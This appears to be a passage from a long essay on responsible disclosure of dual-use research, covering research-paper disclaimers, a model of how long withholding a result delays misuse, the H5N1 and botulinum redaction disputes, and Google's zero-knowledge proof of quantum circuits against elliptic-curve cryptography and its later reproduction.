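Disclaimers might even make the release of risky work more likely. An author who has written a paragraph about misuse may feel that she has done her duty and release a program she would otherwise have withheld. Prunkl and colleagues describe a milder version of this worry, that writing a separate statement leads researchers to treat ethics as a box to tick at the end.

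No study has shown that disclaimers encourage careless publication, which would require finding authors who released a tool because they had written a warning. In Happe and Cito's audit, 19 of the 31 papers that recognised dual use (61%) released their code or the instructions given to the model, compared with eight of the 23 that did not recognise it (35%). That gap is small enough to be chance, and even a firm link could arise because a team that has decided to publish its code has more reason to warn people about it. The papers that released something also gave defenders advice more often than the rest.

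Defenders of disclaimers usually argue that they create a record and a habit. They do create a record. Ashurst and colleagues could measure how far impact statements favoured positive effects only because NeurIPS had required authors to write them. Authors who have described a specific misuse in print cannot later claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and readers can ask what they did about it. A vague statement such as "this work could be misused" does little to hold authors accountable.

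The evidence for a habit is weaker, and the habit might be a bad one. One respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey expected the statements to become "pro forma with time", as authors copied from earlier papers. ICML's ready-made sentence, introduced a few years later, suggests the respondent was right. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents chose examples of impact statements. Good examples could teach beginners what to look for, but they would also give other authors something to copy.

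Both sides could agree to change the questions conferences ask authors. An author can answer a question about who might be harmed by writing a good paragraph, without changing their plans. Happe and Cito would instead ask "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?", which would require an author who has taken no such steps to say so in print.

### What a before-and-after study could show

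None of this research can show that disclaimers cause authors to behave better or worse. In 2020 NeurIPS required a statement in every accepted paper, which left no comparable group of papers without one. Happe and Cito compared authors who chose to mention misuse with authors who did not, but a cautious person is likely both to warn about misuse and to take precautions. They could also see only what the papers reported, so a team that quietly alerted a company would look the same as one that told no one.

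The 2026 conference rules offer a better opportunity for comparison, because most of the 54 papers predate them and can serve as a baseline. Happe and Cito predict that the gap between recognising misuse and preventing it may persist. Authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing who is affected and what could go wrong. A team that works with known attacks in an isolated laboratory usually needs no ethics review and has no new flaws to disclose.

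To test the prediction, researchers could apply the same coding to papers published under the new rules. They would also need a comparison, since habits might change for other reasons, such as growing alarm about what AI agents can do. If concrete countermeasures became more common at USENIX Security, which has detailed requirements, but not at AsiaCCS, the rules would be a plausible cause. The 1,154 papers from 2024 that Sri Ramulu and colleagues studied provide a wider baseline for security research in general, from just before USENIX began to require an ethics section in every submission.

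Such a study could still go wrong in several ways. A conference that rejects papers without an ethics section will publish only papers that have one, so researchers would have to count actions instead of sections, such as whether a team warned the affected company before publication. Even the release of code would be hard to interpret, because USENIX, in its *Ethics and open science policy*, pushes cautious authors to release code while also asking them to think about misuse. Authors with little to say about ethics may also submit to conferences that don't require an ethics section. Hantke and colleagues, who tracked mentions of ethics in security papers from 2000 to 2024, warn that mentions can rise simply because fields that have always discussed ethics, such as research on how people use security tools, make up a growing share of the papers.

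USENIX's decision to make the section optional again for 2027 allows a second test of the rule's effect. If authors took more precautions while the rule was in force and fewer after it lapsed, a general trend would be a less likely explanation. If nothing changed in 2027, either authors had kept the habit or the rule had never affected them, and the earlier figures would help distinguish between the two.

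An experiment would be even more convincing. The two-committee test at NeurIPS showed that large conferences can run trials on themselves. When authors register a paper, a conference could ask a random half of them whom they have warned and what they plan to withhold. Comparing the two halves a year later would show whether the questions had changed what authors did. To learn whether fewer people were harmed, researchers would also have to trace real attacks back to published tools, which they have not tried in any of the studies so far.

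## When withholding a result reduces harm

A disclaimer cannot stop a misuser who ignores it. Withholding a result can stop him, provided he cannot get it elsewhere. The full argument for withholding has five premises:

1. Misusers would use the result if they had it.
2. They could not soon get it any other way.
3. Defenders would gain less from publication than misusers would.
4. Defenders will use the delay to prepare.
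5. The secret will hold until they are ready.

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for comparing how much publishing a result helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out benefits other than defense, such as economic growth, so a result that fails their test could still be worth publishing.

### Whether misusers need the paper

Many people who want to do harm cannot use advanced research, and they often have simpler means. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, recalls that the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Another cult made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 by contaminating salad bars with *Salmonella*, which took no advanced science.

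These cases weaken the argument for withholding a result that only a well-equipped laboratory could apply, but they matter much less for a ready-made tool. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers read and understand research, and how much money and extra skill they would need to apply it. With the right attack code, someone with very little expertise can exploit some software flaws. Attackers may also be able to use defensive knowledge, for example by studying a detector to evade it. The scale of the possible damage matters too, since a small chance of a pandemic may outweigh a near certainty of petty fraud. But greater danger also makes a warning more valuable, so high stakes alone are not a reason for secrecy.

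Misusers might also get the result without the paper, by discovering it themselves, getting it from other misusers or waiting for another team to publish it. In 2019 two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was releasing in stages. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that authors should consider all possible misusers, not just the most capable. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may employ people who can rebuild a model, but many smaller groups have neither the staff nor the computers to do so. After the students published their copy, those groups could use it instead of rebuilding the model themselves.

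Shevlane and Dafoe think that an author should disregard the chance that someone else will publish and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every team could publish on the grounds that another was about to. This is good advice for people trying to agree on a norm, but a lone author cannot use it to judge whether withholding her result will protect anyone. If ten teams have the result, the most optimistic one may publish it and so decide for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

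### What defenders gain

Publication can alert defenders to a problem or give them ideas for a solution. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, defenders gain little if they would soon have found the knowledge themselves, or if the technology has only one obvious misuse, which everyone already knows. They gain more if publication brings many new people to work on a solution. Even then, they benefit only if a good solution is possible and can reach everyone at risk at a bearable cost.

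Software flaws meet most of these conditions, because a patch is quick to write and distribute and usually removes the flaw completely. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Permanent secrecy would therefore hurt defenders much more than it would hinder attackers.

Other weaknesses can't be patched. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in each building. Locksmiths, whose field was more secretive than his, called him irresponsible. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme case. If scientists had published how to do it in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities but no better able to build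 shelters.

Some AI researchers borrowed the case for disclosure from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published its code so that others could study the threat and build defences. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a language model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they were a reason for more openness.

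Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with software security holds. AI systems imitate people, so their misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals have used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Warning the public about fake text and speech might also make people distrust true information.

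Automatic detection also has limits. Grover's developers found that fake articles that had slipped past their detector were harder to catch unless they retrained it on many of these articles. Detecting synthetic voices might require monitoring private calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real speakers. Large technology companies may need the published research least, because their many AI researchers could reach the same insight themselves.

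Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They reason from general features of the field and do not measure the effect of any publication. They expect the balance to vary within AI. For instance, a method that uses AI to find software flaws is closer to computer security research, because defenders can run it on their own code and patch what it finds. Researchers can shift the balance toward defense by putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those first.

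### How much time a secret buys

Another group may well release a withheld result eventually, but Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that a delay can still help if it gives people time to build defences. A simple model gives an idea of how much time they get. Suppose that people who would misuse or publish the result rediscover it at an average rate of r times a year, and that defenders need T years to prepare. The chance that nobody has rediscovered it after t years is e^(-rt). Adding up that chance over the T years (integrating it from 0 to T) gives the expected head start:

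(1 - e^(-rT)) / r

The head start ends when someone rediscovers the result or when the defenders finish, whichever happens first. If they need three years, the model gives these figures:

| Average time to rediscovery | Expected head start | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.8 years | 86% |
| 5 years | 2.3 years | 55% |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5% |
| 2 months | 2 months | Almost none |

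If rediscovery takes five years on average, defenders can expect to get more than three-quarters of the time they need, but they still fail to finish first in almost half of cases. Defenders who work fast do better. If they need only one month and rediscovery takes two months on average, they finish first about 61% of the time. A short delay for a software patch can therefore make sense even when others are looking for the same flaw.

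The model leaves out several factors. The rate of rediscovery probably rises over time, rather than staying constant, as computers get cheaper and other researchers publish related work. It may also jump if the authors announce that they have a result, as Google did when it withheld its quantum circuits. The head start measures only time, and the safety gained in that time depends on the defence. A vaccine that is three-quarters finished protects nobody, whereas a bank gets most of the benefit once it has warned three-quarters of its customers. The model also assumes that publication would give defenders no head start, although misusers usually need time to apply what they read. And it treats T as fixed, although publication might shorten it by bringing in more people to work on a defence.

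AI systems that do research raise r, because more people can search for a result and each search takes less time. People who give similar tools the same task may also get the same answer. The clearest evidence comes from the maintainers of Linux, the free operating system. Willison (2026) quotes one of them, Willy Tarreau, on reports to the private security list for the kernel, the system's core. The list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, but by April 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, it also received duplicate reports of bugs from different people, which Tarreau called "something that never happened before".

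Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another Linux maintainer, wrote that duplicates were arriving within the few days it takes to adopt a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told contributors in May that if they had found a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). The kernel's new documentation requires people to report such bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware.

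In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that programmers should refuse to keep secret any flaw found with a language model. He writes that they cannot know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet, and that secrecy slows the repair. He was answering a participant in the same email discussion who called public reporting "absurd" and wanted maintainers to handle the flaws privately. The head-start model lends Bachmeyer some support. If rediscovery takes three days on average and a fix takes a week, defenders finish first only about one time in ten.

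However, the duplicate reports come from people who chose to report the flaw, so they do not show how many attackers have found it. A public report also reveals the flaw to attackers who had not been looking for it. Bachmeyer's advice is best where working in public makes the repair much faster. It applies less well to a result that requires an unreleased model or a huge amount of computing, because outsiders may not be able to rediscover it until they have similar systems.

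### Whether defenders prepare and the secret holds

Defenders cannot use a delay to prepare for a danger they have not heard about, and a vague warning may not be enough to get them funding. An author can give selected defenders the details and set a publication date, so that they know how long they have. If no defence is possible, as with nuclear weapons, withholding can only postpone the harm, which is still worthwhile if the delay lasts several decades but achieves very little if it lasts two months.

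Secrets also leak. Authors give talks, email drafts and store files on computers that someone could break into. The model can include leaks by adding their rate to the rate of rediscovery. If a leak and a rediscovery would each take five years on average, defenders who need three years can expect a head start of about 1.7 years instead of 2.3. The result only has to stay secret from likely misusers until the defenders finish, even if the best laboratories in the world find it sooner.

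Telling more defenders speeds up preparation but makes a leak more likely. An author can fairly easily tell five banks in confidence, but doing the same with laboratories all over the world is much harder, as a US advisory board discovered in 2012.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams submitted papers describing how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*. US officials sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee on research that others could misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the board had no legal authority over publication.

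In December 2011 all 23 board members voted to recommend that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their reasons. The members called the advice "unprecedented" for the life sciences and compared their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s. They thought the world should learn that such a virus was possible, so it could prepare, without learning how to make one.

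The US government accepted the advice and began to work on a way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need. *Science* made this a condition, and Holtcamp reports that the journal wanted a "written, transparent plan" for supplying the missing details to "all those responsible scientists who request it". Someone would then have to decide which scientists counted as responsible. A commentary from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, recommended giving that decision to a global health organisation, because national-security officials would judge scientists by their citizenship.

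The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012 to look for a practical answer. Under tight security, they read both the full papers and the shortened versions, then discussed who should qualify for access, which organisation should decide, and whether recipients in many countries could keep the details confidential. They concluded that they could not set up a system for restricted access quickly, and that redaction was "not viable" when health officials needed the information urgently. Some added that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, since neither team had used new methods. The group preferred full publication, once the public had heard an explanation and experts had reviewed the safety of the work.

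The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of the papers and some confidential information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term. They expected the details to help countries watch for dangerous strains, and feared other governments would resent the United States for withholding them. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could immediately be used for harm, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of it.

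Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that the reversal also had a practical reason, because there was no good international system for passing on the details "and no agency was willing to take it on". On April 20 the US government endorsed full publication, The Scientist reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. Dutch export controls delayed Fouchier's paper, according to The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*, and *Science* published it in June.

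Several premises of the case for redaction were weak. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time with familiar methods, so other good laboratories could probably have done the same, though few terrorists had such a laboratory. Fouchier had also told a conference in Malta about his result in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. By the time the board voted, it could therefore hope to protect only the details.

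The board had to rely on judgement to decide whether misusers would gain more than defenders, and a third of its members disagreed with the final answer. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) notes that experts' estimates of the risk of an accident differed by several orders of magnitude. Governments and scientists made some use of the delay. Flu researchers paused the riskiest experiments for a year, and the US government adopted a policy of reviewing dangerous research earlier, but nobody produced a way to share the details safely.

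That last failure mattered most because the defenders who needed the details worked in many countries, and nobody would take charge of sending them the papers in confidence. The journals never published the redacted versions, so we can't tell from this case whether redaction would have kept the method from anyone who wanted to misuse it.

### What withholding costs

Secrecy can leave errors uncorrected. For months the press and public believed that the laboratory strains of bird flu were as deadly as the wild virus. *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing* (Yong, 2012) reports that the animals infected through the air had survived. Fouchier said that some board members had also misunderstood this because his first draft was unclear. He had not felt free to correct the press while the journal and the board were reviewing his paper.

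In 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at California's public health department announced a new type of botulinum toxin, which they said no available treatment could neutralise. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their paper but agreed to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence in case someone used it to make a weapon. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, wrote to the journal that other laboratories could not evaluate the discovery without the materials and data. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that Arnon's department chose not to reply.

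Arnon had also been slow to share the bacterium. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 to test treatments, but did not receive it until January 2014. When CDC scientists and colleagues in Wisconsin tested it, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre, reported in 2015 that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. One of the researchers suggested that Arnon's team might have used a weaker antitoxin. The secrecy had been based largely on the mistaken belief that no existing antitoxin worked, and it had made that error harder to discover.

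Defenders outside the government lost time as well. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Germany, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients. He said that when he asked Arnon for it, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. The journal's editors had expected Arnon to share his data with reputable scientists but had not set up a way to make sure he did.

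Withholding also distorts who gets credit. Arnon's team got a paper in a respected journal while its rivals could not test the claim. An author who withholds everything can lose the credit to anyone who rediscovers the result. Paul Keim, who had led the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, approved of publishing a warning without the sequence. But in a commentary quoted by CIDRAP, he wrote that it is unethical to hold back competitors "for personal, professional or commercial motives" when public health is at stake. He thought Arnon could have shared the sequence in confidence. Because Arnon had not, other scientists had to work it out again.

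Keim proposed that a neutral third party should hold such data, or that authors should agree in advance to a date for releasing it. Before publication, one of the journal's own reviewers had agreed that the sequence was too dangerous to release immediately, but wanted the authors to wait a year or two until there was a countermeasure and then publish everything. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, after learning from the CDC's early tests that an existing antitoxin worked.

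## Announcing a result while keeping the method secret

In an *existence disclosure*, authors announce a result without saying how they got it. They may want to warn defenders or claim credit without handing out instructions. But readers who see only the announcement cannot tell whether it reports a discovery, a mistake or a bluff. Stephen Arnon's readers, for example, could not check what he said about his new toxin, and part of it was wrong. Giving readers enough detail to check a result in the usual way would probably also let them copy it.

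Most such announcements rely on the authors' reputation. In December 2026, for example, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but offered no proof. Authors who want to give more support for their claim can use cryptographic methods or a third party.

### Proving later what one knew earlier

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a second file that gives the same string. An author can therefore publish the string as a *hash commitment*, keep the file private, and release the file when the danger has passed. Anyone can then hash the file and confirm that the author had that exact file when the string was published.

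Anthropic made such commitments on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws it found had no patch yet, so the team could describe only a few. For others, the team published 15 hashes of documents, each labelled with what the document was supposed to contain, such as an attack that gets past a phone's lock screen. It promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

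Until Anthropic releases a file, the file's hash proves almost nothing about the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Readers in April had to judge the claim from other evidence, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that the developers had already fixed. Contractors hired by Anthropic had also checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

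Cryptographic commitments are most useful for establishing who discovered something first. Arnon could have published a hash of the toxin's genetic sequence, then proved his priority by releasing the sequence once it was safe to do so. Commitments are easier to abuse when the claim is a prediction, because an author can commit to several contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true.

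Someone may be able to work out the contents of a short or guessable file from its hash. Suppose the team behind Parrot, the invented voice-copying program, publishes the hash of a file that lists only the five banks the program fooled. A fraudster could hash every combination of five likely banks until one matched. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

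### Letting a third party hold the details

Access on request lets a few people check the work on everyone else's behalf. The plan to share the bird flu papers this way failed in 2012 because no agency would run it. A study of biological risks published in *Science* in October 2025 had an organisation ready to manage access.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds this material. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and biosecurity experts review each request. The material is tiered by how dangerous it is,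 and successful applicants sign an agreement that can require confidentiality.

This is close to the neutral third party that Paul Keim proposed after the botulinum dispute. It takes the decision away from the authors, who may have rivals among the applicants. Some defenders did not need to apply, since the team had worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to improve their software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page about the study. Most readers still have to take the result on trust, but they have more reason to trust it if people with no stake in the claim have examined the material. As with the bird flu plan, any approved applicant could leak the details, and a committee that reviews requests one by one could be too slow in an emergency.

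### Google's lower estimates

Google's quantum computing team tried to prove its claim to everyone, without choosing who could see the method. The claim concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much of the internet. Each user has a private key, which is a very large number, and a public key, which is a point on a curve. The user's computer finds the public key by adding a fixed starting point to itself as many times as the private key specifies. A computer can do this quickly, but no ordinary computer can feasibly recover the private key from the public key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could. Nobody has built one large enough, and defenders want to know how large it would have to be.

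The answer depends mainly on two figures. *Logical qubits* are reliable units of quantum memory, each made from many unreliable physical ones. *Toffoli gates* are resource-intensive basic operations, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes. The fastest earlier design, from 2023, needed about 200 million Toffoli gates. On March 30, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two designs, or *circuits*, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. Both use less than half as many logical qubits and Toffoli gates as the 2023 design. The first needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the second at most 1,450 and 70 million.

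They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit, a nearly 20-fold reduction. If the machine did half the calculation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it was recorded.

The team had previously published such designs in full, including its circuits for breaking RSA, another widely used system. This time it kept the circuits secret because it thought the risk of misuse was growing. It based this decision on responsible disclosure in computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret for longer if it is hard to fix. Elliptic-curve cryptography is very hard to replace. The users of a cryptocurrency have to agree on any change, and the safer systems take more resources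 to run. Owners who have lost their private keys cannot move their coins to a safer system.

Babbush and colleagues did not want to stay silent either, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may delay the switch until it is too late for an orderly one. But an estimate without evidence could also do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, which an alarming number might shake. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, write that the team consulted the US government and chose a way to disclose the result that would not provide "a roadmap for bad actors". They urge other research teams to do the same.

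Craig Gidney, the co-author who found the main improvement, had intended to publish it. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney 2026), he recalls that people resisted this because they feared some companies, especially hardware makers, would not switch in time. He thought it possible but unlikely that a quantum computer able to break codes would exist within years, with a chance over 10% but not over 50%. The proof was a compromise, and he adds that he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish one.

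### What the proof established

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reader that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the computer security company Trail of Bits, gives a small example in which a public program adds two secret numbers and prints 5. The proof shows that someone ran this program and got 5, but a reader cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

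In Google's case the secret was a circuit, and the public program tested it in four steps:

1. It computed a hash of the circuit and published it, which committed Google to that circuit.
2. It used the contents of the circuit to generate 9,024 random-looking problems, each of which was to add two points on the curve.
3. It simulated the circuit on every problem and checked the answers.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and checked that they stayed within the stated limits.

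An ordinary computer cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but it can simulate one that adds points, because that needs only a restricted set of operations. A tool called SP1 turned the record of the simulation into a short proof that anyone could check. The problems came from the circuit itself, and any change to the circuit would have produced a different set, so Google could not pick easy ones in advance.

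If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of all possible inputs, its chance of getting 9,024 random problems right would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130. Nobody could pass the test by trying one such circuit after another. A circuit that fails on only one input in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time, but that hardly matters to an attacker, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong.

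The proof covers only the addition of two points, for which Google's circuits need at most 2.7 million or 2.1 million Toffoli gates. A full attack performs this step 28 times, and each time it needs another 196,608 gates to look up the next point in a table. The totals are therefore:

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

28 × (2,100,000 + 196,608) ≈ 64 million

The announced limits of 90 million and 70 million are somewhat higher than these totals. Years earlier, researchers had published how to combine the steps, so this part of the argument is well founded, but readers have to check it for themselves.

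*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, lists other gaps. The paper announcing the attack does not analyse in detail how errors build up over the 28 additions. If the errors simply add, a 1% error in each addition would make the attack fail up to 28% of the time, and the attacker would sometimes have to repeat it. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits also assumes that a huge machine can keep its error rate as low as today's small ones do, and the proof provides no evidence about this.

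Symbolic Software complained mainly that outsiders could no longer look for mistakes or improvements in the design and could only check one claim that Google had chosen. Although it had not seen the circuits, the company advised all its clients to start building new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography immediately. It reasoned that preparing too early would only waste some money, whereas stolen data cannot be recovered.

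Babbush and colleagues note the irony that their proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof.

### A forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that it had a circuit with no Toffoli gates, 1,164 qubits and fewer than half as many total operations as Google's. The company had no such circuit, but Google's software accepted the proof.

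Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found two kinds of mistake in the program that tested the circuits. Google's programmers had switched off some safety checks, presumably because each check adds to the computation needed to produce a proof. As a result, if Ryan gave an operation an invalid code number, the program would carry it out without counting it. His circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. The program also let him use the same qubit as both the input and the output of an operation, which erased whatever the qubit held. Operations in a quantum circuit have to be reversible, so no real circuit could do this.

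Babbush and colleagues posted a corrected version on April 15. The mistakes did not affect their scientific claims, but they meant that a dishonest team could have produced a proof that passed the same check. For two weeks, anyone who checked the proof was therefore still relying on Google's reputation.

Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published its testing program with thorough instructions. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs do not remove the need for trust, since readers must rely on programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of experts in the subject. If Google had published the circuit, other researchers could have counted the gates themselves.

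### How the method came out

On June 1, 63 days after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher (2026), a researcher at the French institute Inria, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, together with the code. The circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and up to about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. The qubit counts in the table are for a single addition, and a full attack needs 16 more qubits.

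| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates for one addition | Toffoli gates for a full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

The part of adding two points that takes the most resources is a kind of division, which earlier designs did with a version of Euclid's algorithm. A quantum computer must be able to undo every step, so it needs a lot of memory to keep track of them. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs the algorithm on one pair of numbers and records only the choices made at each step. It then replays those choices on a second pair, which saves memory and gates.

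He took this idea from an earlier paper by members of the Google team. That paper was about a different quantum algorithm that also depends heavily on multiplication. Ivezic (2026) dates it to October 2025 in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. Gidney writes that when the team published the proof, it knew that anyone could work out the method by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together".

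The announcement itself also helped Schrottenloher, who notes that Google's paper makes the overall structure of the attack explicit. That left him to improve the arithmetic inside it. Others had guessed at the rest within days. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a discussion on a mailing list about post-quantum cryptography, one participant found the numbers "not so surprising" and thought Google had probably used optimisations similar to some already in print. Schrottenloher did not dispute Google's reasons for secrecy, which he considered outside the scope of his paper, but he followed the older practice of making his work fully reproducible.

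Open designs soon overtook Google's. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to reduce the qubits and gates needed to add two points. Contestants got down to about 2,000 qubits by refining an older method, then to 1,168 by using Schrottenloher's adaptation of the record-and-replay method from the Google team's earlier paper. By July 26 the best entry used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The contest's problem was slightly easier than Google's, but a contest design adapted to Google's problem still used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits.

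Other researchers reduced either the qubit count or the gate count by increasing the other. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) gives a design that needs only 835 qubits but about two billion Toffoli gates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) cites designs for the full attack that use 24.9 million to 28.2 million gates on 1,380 to 2,022 qubits. Eight months earlier, Google had announced 70 million gates for its faster circuit.

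### Gidney's case against doing it again

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney congratulated him and wrote, "We should just publish openly." Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, and he gave reasons to think that similar secrets would fail too.

He first argues that keeping one secret requires keeping others. Circuits for breaking codes use the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as circuits for harmless purposes, so an improvement to one tends to improve the rest. To protect its method, Google would have had to withhold the October paper as well, and perhaps later work that used the same trick. Google treated the circuits as a single dangerous result that it could withhold while publishing everything else. That might work for a result with few connections to other research, such as the location of one flaw in one program, but it does not work for a better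 way to multiply.

Gidney also blames the announcement for drawing attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. He mentions that a public challenge to improve the point-addition circuit was being set up as a direct result of Google's paper. But Google wanted attention, and presented its paper as a "wake-up call" to colleagues. Full publication would have attracted people too, so the objection is a weak argument for publishing the method instead of a proof. It is still a strong reason to doubt that a team can publicise a danger widely and keep the method to itself.

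Knowing that a solution exists can also make it much easier to find. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Google went further and disclosed how many qubits and gates its solution used, which gave rivals a target and a way to tell when they had reached it. It could have given less away by announcing only that the solution needed far fewer resources than before, but defenders need figures to plan with, and the team feared that a vague warning would look like scaremongering.

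The last danger is to the authors. Publishing a proof reveals who has the secret, and a criminal or a government could threaten them until they gave it up. Gidney writes that publishing one would be "idiotic" in a world where quantum computers could already break codes. In 2026 no machine could run the circuits, so his colleagues were probably in little danger. But Google was trying to keep the circuits from people who might one day have such a machine, and by then his colleagues would be obvious targets. The problem is more immediate for a team that announces unpatched software flaws, since an attacker could use those at once. Publishing the method in full removes the reason to threaten anyone, and so does keeping the result itself secret, for as long as it stays secret.

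Some of these objections apply to any existence disclosure, with or without a proof. Google's strongest reply would be that a proof still guards against false alarms, which a bare announcement does not. But Schrottenloher's open circuits did this better because other people could run them. Ivezic called Google's approach responsible disclosure on the mailing list in April, but wrote in June that Gidney was right. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, another co-author of Google's paper, also co-wrote the paper on the contest, which publishes its circuits in full to help people assess the risk and switch in time.

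### What two months were worth

The two-month delay did not prevent any attacks, because nobody had a machine that could run the circuits. To keep them from a capable attacker, Google would have had to protect them until such a machine existed or until defenders had replaced elliptic-curve cryptography. Google's target for its own switch is 2029. Long and colleagues cite draft US guidance that would discourage the older systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The delay was about a twentieth of the time to Google's target and a much smaller fraction of the time to 2035.

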